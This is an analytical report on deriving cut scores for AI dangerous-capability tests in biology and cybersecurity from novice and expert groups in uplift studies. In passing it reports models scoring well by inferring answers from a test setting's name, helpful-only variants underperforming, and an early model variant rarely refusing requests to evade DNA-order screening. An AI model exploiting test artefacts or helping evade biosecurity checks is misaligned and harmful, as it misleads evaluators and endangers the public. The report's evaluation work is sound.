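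However, somebody has to decide which side of the line each snapshot belongs on, and if they decide from its test scores, the exercise is circular again. Snapshots may also score well for the wrong reasons. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, models had to find which of five designs would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some snapshots inferred from the name of a setting in the test software that only one would.

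Developers also make "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards that lead a model to refuse harmful requests. These mostly improve the measurement of an existing examinee. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra's score rises from 63.3% to 90.0% if its refusals count as correct, and a version that didn't refuse would show how many of the refused questions it could answer. But removing safeguards can have other effects. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. Anthropic found that its own helpful-only version still occasionally refused or underperformed.

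The organiser should use the same kind of version for every model. Otherwise, the cut may separate models that refuse from models that don't. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested whether variants of GPT-6.2 Astra would help someone evade the checks on orders for synthetic DNA (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With the external filters off, an early variant rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. If refusals counted as failures, these two variants of the same model would score at opposite ends of the scale.

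Limiting a model's tools or computing budget looks more promising, because the experts could repeat their assessment under each limit. Astra took 29 hours to produce its first browser attack, so it would presumably have failed under a ten-hour limit. The organiser would then have one version that passed and one that failed, and the experts would have judged both by watching the model work.

It is hard to choose a matching limit for the test that needs a cut, because there is no obvious way to decide how much reasoning effort on a short test corresponds to ten hours of real work. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The ten-hour version could therefore be an "incapable" examinee with a perfect score, which would push the cut up and leave dangerous models below it. An attacker can also pay for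 more hours, so the limited version's failure doesn't prove that the model is harmless.

All these versions belong to the same family, so they barely increase the effective number of models. They can still help a developer find the score at which its own models begin to succeed at a dangerous task, provided the experts assess each version separately.

### Whether "cannot rule out" means borderline

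On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. An organiser might call such a model borderline and set the cut at its score, since the judges who knew it best couldn't place it above or below the Critical threshold.

But "cannot rule out" may describe the judges' uncertainty rather than the model's capability. In August the judges were unsure whether Astra met the threshold. On 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it did. A cut at Astra's score could have been too high, because a somewhat weaker model might also meet the threshold.

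Mythos 5 is a better candidate for the line at CB-2. Anthropic judged that it fell short, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic was similarly uncertain about Mythos 5.1, even after detailed testing. Experts found Mythos 5.1 very good at reviewing literature and planning logistics, but it rarely produced new ideas and made mistakes that took expertise to catch. This sounds more like a model of middling ability than one the judges hadn't examined properly.

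Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below its threshold for automated research partly because AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. According to Mowshowitz, by November the evaluation organisation METR estimated that research at Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below the threshold too, but Mowshowitz disagrees. It is reasonable to call a model borderline when it is this close to the threshold and informed people disagree about it. But the estimate measures the whole company's research, so it is an awkward way to classify a single model.

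Even a borderline model provides only one score, with no spread to check. Adding Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5 would hardly help, because the two models are closely related.

Borderline regression would make better use of the experts. Anthropic had specialists work with Mythos 5.1 and rate its usefulness from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. An organiser could fit a line to several models' test scores plotted against such ratings, then set the cut score at the line's value for a rating near 4, since that rating roughly matches CB-2. These ratings are less circular than labels based on test scores because they come from people who have used the model.

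The biology experts' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4, so the line would have to extend well beyond the data. Suppose five independent models have an average rating of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and their test scores are typically 8 points from the line. The standard error of a cut at 4 would then be almost 15 points. Experts can also disagree a lot about the same model. Two of the three chemistry experts considered Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0.

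Having the same experts rate some older, weaker models would reduce the standard error. If three more models lowered the average rating to 1.5 but raised the standard deviation to 1, the standard error would fall to about 7.6 points. The estimate would still depend on the line remaining straight all the way to a level that no model has reached.

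## Novice and expert groups available from AI uplift studies

Both arms of an uplift study usually contain the same kind of person, because only access to an AI model is supposed to differ. To form a lower and a higher reference group, an organiser needs people with different amounts of training who took the same test under the same conditions. The organiser also needs each person's score, because averages don't show how much the two groups' scores overlap.

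### Written biology tests with an expert baseline

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, come closest to providing both novice and expert groups. They gave eight sets of computer-based biology tasks to 57 novices, defined as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They could also compare the novices with experts on four of the sets.

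Ten of the novices, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between using only the internet and using several AI models as well, so the same ten people form both the unaided and aided groups. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python. They did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each, with or without AI models.

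Each question on the two tests in the table lists several statements, and a correct answer selects all the true ones and no others. The scores are the share of questions answered correctly.

| Test | Unaided novices | Aided novices | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |

On a third test of the same type, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, aided novices scored 0.253, experts scored 0.325, and models working alone scored 0.492. Models alone also beat aided novices on most of the other test sets, so the novices weren't getting all they could from the models.

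In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, which is about three and a half times as high. Their summary says that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio.

The averages come from very few people. Two participants answered each of the 60 virology questions, and about half of the 120 answers were unaided. A score of 0.051 on 60 answers is about three correct. On average, each of the ten novices would have answered six virology questions without AI. If each answer had a 5.1% chance of being right, 73% of people answering six questions would score zero. An individual's score on so few questions is a poor measure of that person's ability, and the novices didn't all answer the same questions. The paper shows individual results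 only in plots.

Less is known about the experts. Zhang and colleagues describe the expert baseline without saying how many experts it included. They cite earlier work in which a leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, even within the virologists' own specialities. Those virologists must have individual scores, so an organiser who wants the spread of scores could ask for the data.

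The time limits also differed. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on these three tests. Experts might have scored higher with as much time as the novices.

The unaided novices may not have tried very hard. Most of those who took the written tests were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. They had little reason to cheat by using AI, but also little reason to persist with a hard question. Somebody planning an attack would presumably be more motivated.

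The researchers classified participants as novices based on the participants' own accounts of their backgrounds. The ten who took the written tests included people with degrees in English, film and communications, but also a graduate in sociology and kinesiology and a psychology master's student concentrating on neuroscience. One unaided participant described answering a question partly from "past wet lab work" (hands-on work in a biology laboratory). One misclassified person can noticeably change the average of a group of ten, particularly when that average is three correct answers out of 60.

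The 47 people with technical backgrounds have a different weakness as a reference group. Only about 15 of them did each of four long tasks, or roughly seven or eight per condition. On one coding task, the aided participants averaged 0.778 and the unaided ones 0.167. Those averages match seven successes among nine people and one among six, which adds up to 15 people, so the whole difference may come from a handful of participants. On another task, everyone in both conditions scored zero.

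Zhang and colleagues had no expert baseline for these tasks, but one may exist elsewhere. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI agents have outperformed the median human expert on three tasks that closely resemble the three coding tasks. An organiser could combine novices from one study with experts from another, as long as the instructions, time limits and marking were the same. These can differ even within a single study. On the longest virology task, the researchers accidentally left out an instruction for the human participants, so they marked one part on seven criteria for people and ten for models.

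The aided novices' scores will also go out of date faster than the other two groups' scores, because these novices used models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic reports that one of its 2026 models, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 0.574 on Anthropic's version of the virology test without a human, about twice the aided novices' score. Novices who used that model would probably score much higher than 0.277. The experts' average of 0.221 doesn't depend on any model, and Anthropic already uses it as its threshold for notable performance on the test.

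### Novices in a laboratory

A much larger group comes from a trial run by the research organisation Active Site and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to two arms. In one, 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In the other, 76 people could use only the internet. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone, without technical instruction and with only harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus.

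This trial defined novices more specifically than the written tests did. Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with mammalian cells, molecular cloning or a common method of measuring genetic material. The two arms averaged 4.4 and 5.0 on a questionnaire about laboratory experience scored from 0 to 30. But half the participants came from biological fields, so many of them knew some biology and were new only to the laboratory. An organiser who pooled them with Zhang and colleagues' ten, most of whom were new to the subject itself, would be mixing two different lower groups.

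The researchers scored each task as a pass or a fail, and the assessors didn't know which arm a sample came from. They also set an intermediate milestone for four of the tasks. The table gives the percentage of each arm that reached each milestone and passed each task. The pass rates for the second, third and fourth tasks are derived from the published differences and ratios between the arms.

| Task | Milestone, internet only | Milestone, with AI | Pass, internet only | Pass, with AI |
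|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 23.7% | 28.6% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| RNA measurement | 9.2% | 18.2% | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| First three tasks together | – | – | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row shows the main outcome. Four people with AI and five without it passed all three tasks, so the trial found no sign that AI helped novices complete the whole sequence. With so few passes, it couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction. The clearest difference was in cell culture. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% passed with AI and 62.5% passed without it, a statistically significant difference.

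After seeing how few people had passed, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to pass a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of the steps, a larger share of the AI arm than of the other arm had completed the step. For each task, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. AI probably gave these novices modest help, mostly with getting further through a task rather than finishing it.

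Scores based on steps completed would suit a reference group better than pass/fail results, because they show differences among people who failed. But the order of the steps needs checking. In virus production, 14 people in the AI arm passed, yet only 10 reached the supposedly easier milestone. The milestone and the final result measured different things. The researchers had also lowered the pass mark to a fifth of its original value after the trial, though before they knew who was in which arm.

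The new pass mark is the nearest thing to an expert group in this trial. The researchers chose it partly to match what their own staff could achieve with the small amounts of material that participants received. They didn't put experts through the same eight weeks, so we don't know how many trained biologists would have passed all three tasks under these conditions. If 95% of them would have passed, the tasks separate experts from novices very well, but if only 40% would have, many of the failures may be due to the conditions rather than to lack of skill.

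The analysis code is public, but the data statement doesn't offer individual results. The paper reports how many people reached each step of each task, which is enough to rebuild either arm's distribution on a single task. These counts don't show whether the people who did well on one task also did well on another, so an organiser couldn't calculate the spread of total scores.

Within this group, people with more laboratory experience were no more likely to pass cell culture, while people who did better on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to pass. The eligibility rule had already excluded anyone with much experience, so there was little variation in experience left to affect the results. Still, 153 people with nearly the same training record had very different results, which shows that the record is only a proxy for skill.

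The trial also showed how badly people can misjudge novices. The researchers planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only arm would complete the core sequence, and subject experts and skilled forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12%, but only 6.6% did. The planners also assumed that 58.5% would pass molecular cloning without AI, about three times the actual rate. A panel using an item-centred method has to make similar guesses about imaginary examinees, so these errors are a good argument for testing real ones. One of the trial's researchers writes for METR that novices' baseline ability had been a major point of disagreement until the trial measured it.

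*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) describes an earlier, much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which randomly assigned ten employees with no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and one of OpenAI's models. Each attempted a three-day biology procedure and could try again after failing. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed it, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would happen about 26% of the time. The pilot published a pass or fail for each day of each attempt, which is more detail about each person than the larger trial provides, but it covers very few people.

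### Plans and protocols marked by experts

Other studies ask people to write a plan or a laboratory protocol, which experts then mark. Of all the uplift studies, one that OpenAI ran in 2024 has the most suitable design. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 students. Everyone had internet access, and some people in each group were randomly given GPT-4 as well, which produced four groups of students and experts with and without AI. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant.

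GPT-4 is long out of date, so the aided groups are now mainly of historical interest. The unaided students and experts are still useful because they answered the same questions without a model. To use these unaided groups, an organiser would need today's graders to mark as the 2024 graders did, and could check this by having them re-mark some of the old answers.

Anthropic's recent trials use people with more training. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited biologists with PhDs but no background in biological weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that had already been published. Graders scored each protocol out of 96 and counted how many of 18 critical errors it contained, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

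The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, and the ten who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Six people had only the internet, and their protocols were significantly worse than those of the Mythos Preview group. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 over five attempts. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 in the model-assisted group would be notable. The best protocol in each model-assisted group had two errors.

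These groups are small enough for incidental differences to matter. In an earlier trial, ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than the ten people who used its successor. The earlier group had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later group had three. The extra day may have helped, or the earlier group may have contained better biologists.

These biologists are hard to assign to a reference group. They have far more training than the people described in Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, who have a basic technical background, but they aren't specialists in the task. On a virology test they are closest to a middle group, a bit like the surgical resident who has done 40 operations.

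Anthropic also gave ten biologists of the same kind up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe on paper. External experts judged that none of the plans was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In a separate exercise, more than a dozen specialists worked with the model and, by their own ratings, could consistently produce largely feasible plans. The specialists rated their own plans while outside experts rated the biologists', so the apparent difference between a middle and a higher group could partly come from who did the rating.

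The largest expert group with a common score comes from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies. Since 2018, it has given 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology a test in designing genetic sequences. They were told to spend no more than two or three hours on it, and a computer marks the results. Anthropic compares its models with the group's 75th percentile and top score, which requires individual scores. Mythos Preview passed the 75th percentile on both parts of the test but did not pass the top score on either.

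Because this group has 57 people, chance would affect its average much less than that of any of Anthropic's trial groups. But Dyno drew them all from the top of the field, so there is no lower group to compare them with. The test also measures a general design skill rather than the ability to make a weapon. Anthropic describes that skill as a common input to many biological threats.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines novices more carefully than the other studies do. The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, studied planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and set limits on participants' training in each field. Biology participants needed at least one university-level course in a relevant subject, and could be studying for a degree in the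 field but not have finished it. Nuclear participants needed no courses and could have taken at most two. An organiser can check rules like these against a transcript instead of relying on participants' self-descriptions.

Experts who didn't know which group had written a plan marked each of its stages for accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales, and estimated the plan's chance of success. The study confirmed a material gain from AI only for radiological attacks. The experts served only as markers, so the study can provide a novice group but no higher one. It also compares the model's instructions with those of an experienced teacher with a PhD, but the markers have to imagine the teacher's instructions.

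The design has three arms. The first planned without AI on the first day and revised its plans with AI on the second. The second planned without AI and then stopped, and the third used AI from the start. The first arm provides an unaided and an aided score for each person, which helps show how individuals respond to AI. But nobody revised a plan without AI, so any improvement on the second day could be partly due to the extra time. The third arm is the better choice for a clean group of aided novices.

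Some studies score teams rather than individuals. Gupta and colleagues describe an exercise by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which 15 teams of several types planned biological attacks, some with AI models from summer 2023 and some without. The viability of the plans didn't differ significantly between teams with and without the models. Such an exercise provides at most 15 examinees for setting a cut score, regardless of team size.

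### Hackers and software developers

In cybersecurity, researchers can usually use a simulated network to test people on something close to the dangerous task. Skilled people are also easier to find, because companies employ penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses.

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for a penetration test and matched them in pairs, mainly by experience. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack identical copies of a network. Two experts rated the seriousness of each weakness found, and a third settled disagreements. Participants earned between 1 and 8 points for each weakness, and their score was the total.

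The group with AI found more valid weaknesses and reached more machines, although someone without AI had the highest individual score. The same AI agent working alone never got into any of the network's internal machines. The test was realistic and gave each person a score, but the two groups were matched on experience, so neither can serve as the higher group.

An organiser could regroup the 20 unaided participants by experience and compare, for example, the seven least experienced with the seven most experienced. Yu and colleagues must have recorded each person's experience, since they matched participants on it. The lower group would still be people who had volunteered for a penetration test, not people who had never tried to break into anything.

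*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) aims to recruit 60 freelance software developers, who may have no security training, and test how well they repair security flaws with and without AI. Participants first do two training exercises, and the researchers exclude anyone who passes neither. Passing an exercise is better evidence of basic programming skill than a description on a freelancing website. But excluding the weakest people would tend to raise the novice group's average. Repairing a flaw is also a different skill from exploiting one.

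Neither study has separate novice and expert arms. The best place to look for such groups may be an experiment by Basque and colleagues on reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). According to Yu and colleagues, the benefit of AI in that experiment depended on the user's expertise, so the participants must have differed in skill.

### The groups side by side

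The table sorts participants by their training for the specific task, so a biologist with a PhD counts as "in between" on a test of specialised virology.

| Study | Novices | In between | Experts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 on written tests, 47 on coding and design | None | On four test sets, number not given | Mostly share of questions correct |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | None | None | Passes and steps completed |
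| Los Alamos pilot | 10 | None | None | Pass or fail for each day |
| OpenAI, 2024 | None | 50 students | 50 | Marks out of 10 |
| Anthropic, protocol trial | None | 28 | None | Marks out of 96 and critical errors |
| Anthropic, catastrophe planning | None | 10 | More than a dozen, rated differently | Expert ratings |
| Dyno's test, used by Anthropic | None | None | 57 | Two automatic scores |
| Gupta and colleagues | People with little training in the field | None | Only as markers | Expert ratings |
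| Yu and colleagues | None | 40 with mixed experience | Not separated | Points for weaknesses found |
| *Helpful or Harmful?* | Target of 60 developers | None | None | Success at repairing flaws |

Only Zhang and colleagues have scores from both novices and experts on the same test, and none of these studies has all three kinds of people.

Experts are scarce partly because developers ask about novices first, and partly because experts are harder to recruit. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, which expects studies of expert teams to be substantially harder. But giving a few experts a test that novices have already taken would be much cheaper than starting a new trial. If both groups had the same spread, 76 unaided novices and ten experts would give a cut score with a standard error of about 0.17 standard deviations, only slightly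 worse than with 18 people in each group.

Researchers could also check novice status more carefully, with little extra effort, by asking for transcripts (which the rules used by Gupta and colleagues would allow) or giving a short qualifying test. That test should use different questions from the test that needs a cut score, so that the organiser doesn't choose the lower group by its score.

The lack of participants between novice and expert is more serious, because the science graduates in Anthropic's threshold for known weapons belong in that range. Of the 153 participants in the Active Site trial, only 22 said they had a bachelor's or master's degree in any subject. Gupta and colleagues exclude anyone who has finished a biology degree from the biological part of their study. The 47 people with technical backgrounds in Zhang and colleagues' study are a closer match, but they did the long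 coding and design tasks. The expert baselines are for the written tests, which the other ten participants took.

Apart from Anthropic's biologists, the table also includes hardly anyone trained in a neighbouring field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that such experts could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A chemist who needs some virology, for example, might have good laboratory habits and know when an answer looks wrong, but lack the facts that a model can supply. These experts would probably score between the novices and the specialists, which is where the cut has to go.

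## Drawing a cut score for AI from human groups

Anthropic and OpenAI already compare their models with people. Most of their published cut scores in biology come from experts alone, and a few come from no human group. The last column of the table gives the share of experts who would score below each cut score.

| Test | Used by | Mark | People behind it | Experts who fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
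| Virology Capabilities Test | Anthropic | Expert average, 22.1% | 36 virologists | About half |
| Virology Capabilities Test | OpenAI | About the 80th percentile, 31% | The same 36 | About 80% |
| Errors in published protocols | OpenAI | 80th percentile, 54% | 19 scientists with PhDs | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | OpenAI | 80th percentile, 36.4% | 12 scientists with PhDs | 80% |
| Tacit knowledge | OpenAI | Expert consensus, 80% | Number not given | Not given |
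| RNA design | Anthropic | 75th percentile, then the top score | 57 people | 75%, then all |
| Long virology tasks | Anthropic | Fixed at 80% | None | Not known |

For the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI bases the cut score on the most common expert answer to each question. A group's most common answer is usually better than a typical member's because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Most experts would therefore probably score below this cut score too.

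### Marks set from experts alone

A contrasting-groups cut depends on the means and spreads of both groups. If an organiser looks only at experts, nobody can estimate how many novices would pass, but the cut fixes the false negative rate in advance. If experts are the higher group, a cut at their average misses half of them and a cut at their 80th percentile misses four in five, which is a lot when the ability is dangerous.

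This could matter for the test on published protocols, where GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% and fell short of the 54% mark. Suppose the 19 scientists averaged 42% and novices averaged 10%, both with a standard deviation of 14 points. The scientists' 80th percentile would then be about 54%, but the contrasting-groups cut would be 26%, well below Astra's score.

Percentiles from small groups are also imprecise. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile is close to the third-highest score. The person with that score could rank anywhere from the 52nd to the 95th percentile of all such experts (95% interval).

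Some evaluators report a model's percentile without setting a cut score. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on four written tests and placed it at the 100th percentile of human specialists on all of them. It scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, 56.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, 64.7% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and 53.2% on World Class Biology, which tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

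A model can't rise above the 100th percentile, however much it improves. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the next model scored 68% on World Class Biology, about nine points more than the released GPT-5.5, and it too beat every specialist. The specialists' scores can also be unreliable, because many answered only some of the questions. One person outscored GPT-5.5 on World Class Biology but had answered only two questions.

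### Fixed marks

A fixed mark requires no human scores, but someone still has to justify it. OpenAI set a mark of 30% for a test of predicting which proteins bind to a target, according to its GPT-5.6 system card. The company consulted 20 outside experts and its own specialists, and reasoned that biological experiments take many steps and that errors compound. Someone who succeeds at 80% of steps gets through five in a row about a third of the time, while someone who succeeds at 30% does so about once in 400 attempts.

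This argument for a high mark is reasonable when each question resembles a step in the real work, but it doesn't apply to the Virology Capabilities Test. Practising virologists average 22% on it and still do their jobs, so the score can't be their success rate in the laboratory.

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025) defines a model's capability level as the difficulty level at which its success rate falls to a preset figure, such as 10%. To find it, the evaluator sorts tasks by difficulty level and runs the model several times on each task. A separate study of possible attacks then determines which capability levels are worrying.

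The difficulty level assigned to a model depends heavily on the preset success rate. On Irregular's main hacking test, OpenAI reports success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11% on easy challenges, 12% on medium ones, 5% on hard ones and zero on the hardest. A 10% rule would place the model at medium, and a 5% rule would place it at hard. GPT-5.5, with rates of 6%, 6%, 4% and zero, would not reach even the easy level under the 10% rule but would reach medium under the 5% rule.

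### What happens when a model passes a mark

None of these marks triggers a decision by itself, though OpenAI's come closest. OpenAI calls them "indicative thresholds", and its main reason for treating Astra as High in biology was that the model passed three of the four. It had reasoned the same way about the GPT-5.6 models. But two passes were enough for it to treat GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as High. Astra passed none of the four current marks for the Critical level, and OpenAI decided that the model didn't need that label.

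Anthropic describes a score above one of its marks as "notable". Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks and 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, so it passed all three marks. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model may have crossed the company's threshold for known weapons.

The RNA design test shows more clearly that a mark only informs the decision. Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile of the 57 people on both parts of the test. On one part it also beat the 90th percentile, and one of its eight attempts beat the best person. Anthropic still placed the model below its threshold for new weapons, mainly because of weaknesses that experts found when working with it. Anthropic considers automated tests necessary but not sufficient for this decision. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment, also describes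 the decision as dependent on evaluations that need a lot of human work.

SecureBio's percentiles inform the developer, which then makes its own decision.

A contrasting-groups cut could have the same advisory role. It would still be an improvement, because the people weighing the evidence would know roughly how many novices and experts the cut misclassifies.

### Choosing the examinee

To calculate such a cut, an organiser must first decide whether the examinee is the model alone or a novice aided by the model. The wording of the threshold often makes this clear. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons and OpenAI's High level in biology both concern help for people with little training, so the aided novice is the natural examinee. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity describes a model working without human help, so the model should take the test alone. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons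 is less clear, because the model has to replace a rare expert but works as part of a well-resourced team.

Developers nearly always test the model alone because it is much quicker. SecureBio had access to the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for eight days, whereas the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study took the written tests over two months. By the time a study like that is finished, the developer may have released another model.

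A model's score is an unreliable substitute for the score of a novice aided by it. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, models alone scored 0.605 and aided novices scored 0.422. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the best model alone scored 0.211 and aided novices scored 0.278. So an organiser can't assume that the model's score is an upper limit on what a novice could score with its help.

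An aided novice's score also depends on how well they use the model. Most of Zhang and colleagues' aided participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure which model to believe when the answers differed. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A few hours of training could therefore raise the score without any change in the model. The organiser should decide beforehand how much practice the novices get, which models they may use and how long they may take.

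Refusals should count toward an aided novice's score, because a model that refuses to answer is less useful to the novice, but a model tested alone should be a version that doesn't refuse. The distinction may matter little in practice, since nearly 90% of the aided participants showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

### Choosing the groups

The Virology Capabilities Test makes the best worked example because published averages exist for both novices and experts. Zhang and colleagues report averages of 0.051 for unaided novices and 0.222 for experts. The expert figure is almost certainly the 22.1% that OpenAI attributes to 36 virologists, apart from rounding.

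The novices' average can't go much lower. Someone who marked statements true or false at random would get a four-statement question entirely right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question about one time in a thousand. People with even less education than these novices would therefore produce nearly the same cut.

A lower group with more education might score higher. If unaided science graduates, the group specified in Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, averaged 0.10, a cut halfway between the two groups' averages would rise from 0.137 to 0.161. More models would fall below the higher cut and be cleared, so using science graduates as the lower group isn't necessarily the cautious choice, even if it matches the threshold better.

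The expert average is probably too high for this purpose. SecureBio often gives specialists only questions chosen to suit their fields, while a model has to answer all 322. A virologist who works on influenza would presumably do worse on questions about other viruses. If the experts had answered every question and averaged 0.16, the halfway point would fall to about 0.11.

The higher group should also consist of people who could do what the threshold describes. Nobody selected these 36 virologists for their ability to produce a dangerous virus, and some may have spent their careers on computer models or plant diseases. A cut between their scores and the novices' separates people who know little virology from people who know a lot, but someone must still judge whether that knowledge is enough to cause harm.

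### Finding the spreads

Neither group has a published standard deviation, but one can be estimated for the experts from OpenAI's account. In a normal distribution, the 78th percentile is 0.77 standard deviations above the mean. The 8.7-point difference between 22.1% and 30.8% would therefore imply a standard deviation of about 11.3 points, or 0.113.

Part of that spread comes from luck with the questions. If each expert had answered 30 questions, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.076, and the standard deviation of the experts' real ability would be only about 0.084. Luck affects a model's score much less when the model takes the whole test several times, so 0.084 would be the better figure to use. The actual number of questions per expert would determine how much of the spread to attribute to luck.

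The novices' standard deviation has to be assumed. Even their individual scores would not help much to estimate it, because each novice gave only about six unaided answers, and with so few, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.09. Each novice would need to answer about 30 questions to reduce that to 0.04.

The example below assumes 0.04 for novices and 0.10 for experts. The novices' figure is little more than a guess, but it is reasonable for it to be smaller than the experts' because novices' scores cluster just above zero.

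### Computing the cut

If the two standard deviations are equal, the cut is the midpoint of 0.051 and 0.222, which is 0.137. With the assumed standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.10, the crossing-point formula gives 0.119. The next table varies the assumptions, with error rates taken from the fitted curves.

| Novices' SD | Experts' SD | Other assumption | Cut | Novices at or above | Experts below |
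|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | None | 0.137 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.04 | 0.10 | None | 0.119 | 4.5% | 15% |
| 0.04 | 0.113 | None | 0.119 | 4% | 18% |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | None | 0.095 | 1.4% | 10% |
| 0.06 | 0.10 | None | 0.132 | 9% | 18% |
| 0.04 | 0.10 | Skewed curves | 0.105 | 10% | 11% |
| 0.04 | 0.10 | False negatives five times as bad | 0.082 | 22% | 8% |

The experts' spread has very little effect on the cut score. Raising the spread from 0.10 to 0.113 leaves the cut score at 0.119, and lowering the spread to 0.084 moves it to 0.120. The novices' spread matters more, but nobody has measured it.

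The shape of the curves also matters. A normal curve with a mean of 0.051 and a standard deviation of 0.04 puts about 10% of novices below zero, the lowest possible score on this test. The row for skewed curves keeps the same means and standard deviations but uses beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1. This lowers the cut to 0.105 and more than doubles the estimated share of novices who would pass. If the organiser has to pick one unweighted number, a cut between 0.105 and 0.119 is easier to defend than 0.137, because 0.137 assumes equal spreads, which are hard to believe here.

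The last row assumes equal numbers of novices and experts among the examinees. Treating a missed expert as five times as bad as a flagged novice moves the cut to 0.082, a bigger change than any of the alternative spreads produced.

All these cuts are also uncertain because the two averages have sampling error. The novices' average is based on about 60 answers, so its standard error is about 0.028 if the answers are independent. The experts' average is based on 36 experts and has a standard error of about 0.019. The midpoint then has a standard error of 0.017 and a 95% interval from about 0.10 to 0.17.

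### Placing models and aided novices against it

Recent models, including Astra at 0.558 and Mythos 5.1 at 0.58, are far above every cut in the table. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives Beam a score of 0.52, which tied for third among 13 models. All 13 also scored between 0.483 and 0.61 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Zhang and colleagues' averages on that test, 0.104 for novices and 0.310 for experts, would give a midpoint of 0.207.

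The uncertainty about the spreads doesn't change the result for these models, because even a cut three times as high would classify them the same way. The result means only that they score more like virologists than like novices, and it is the same for all of them, so the test can no longer help a regulator decide which frontier models need more safeguards than others. The exact cut would matter for a small model that scored 0.11, for instance, or on a harder test, where current models might fall between the two groups.

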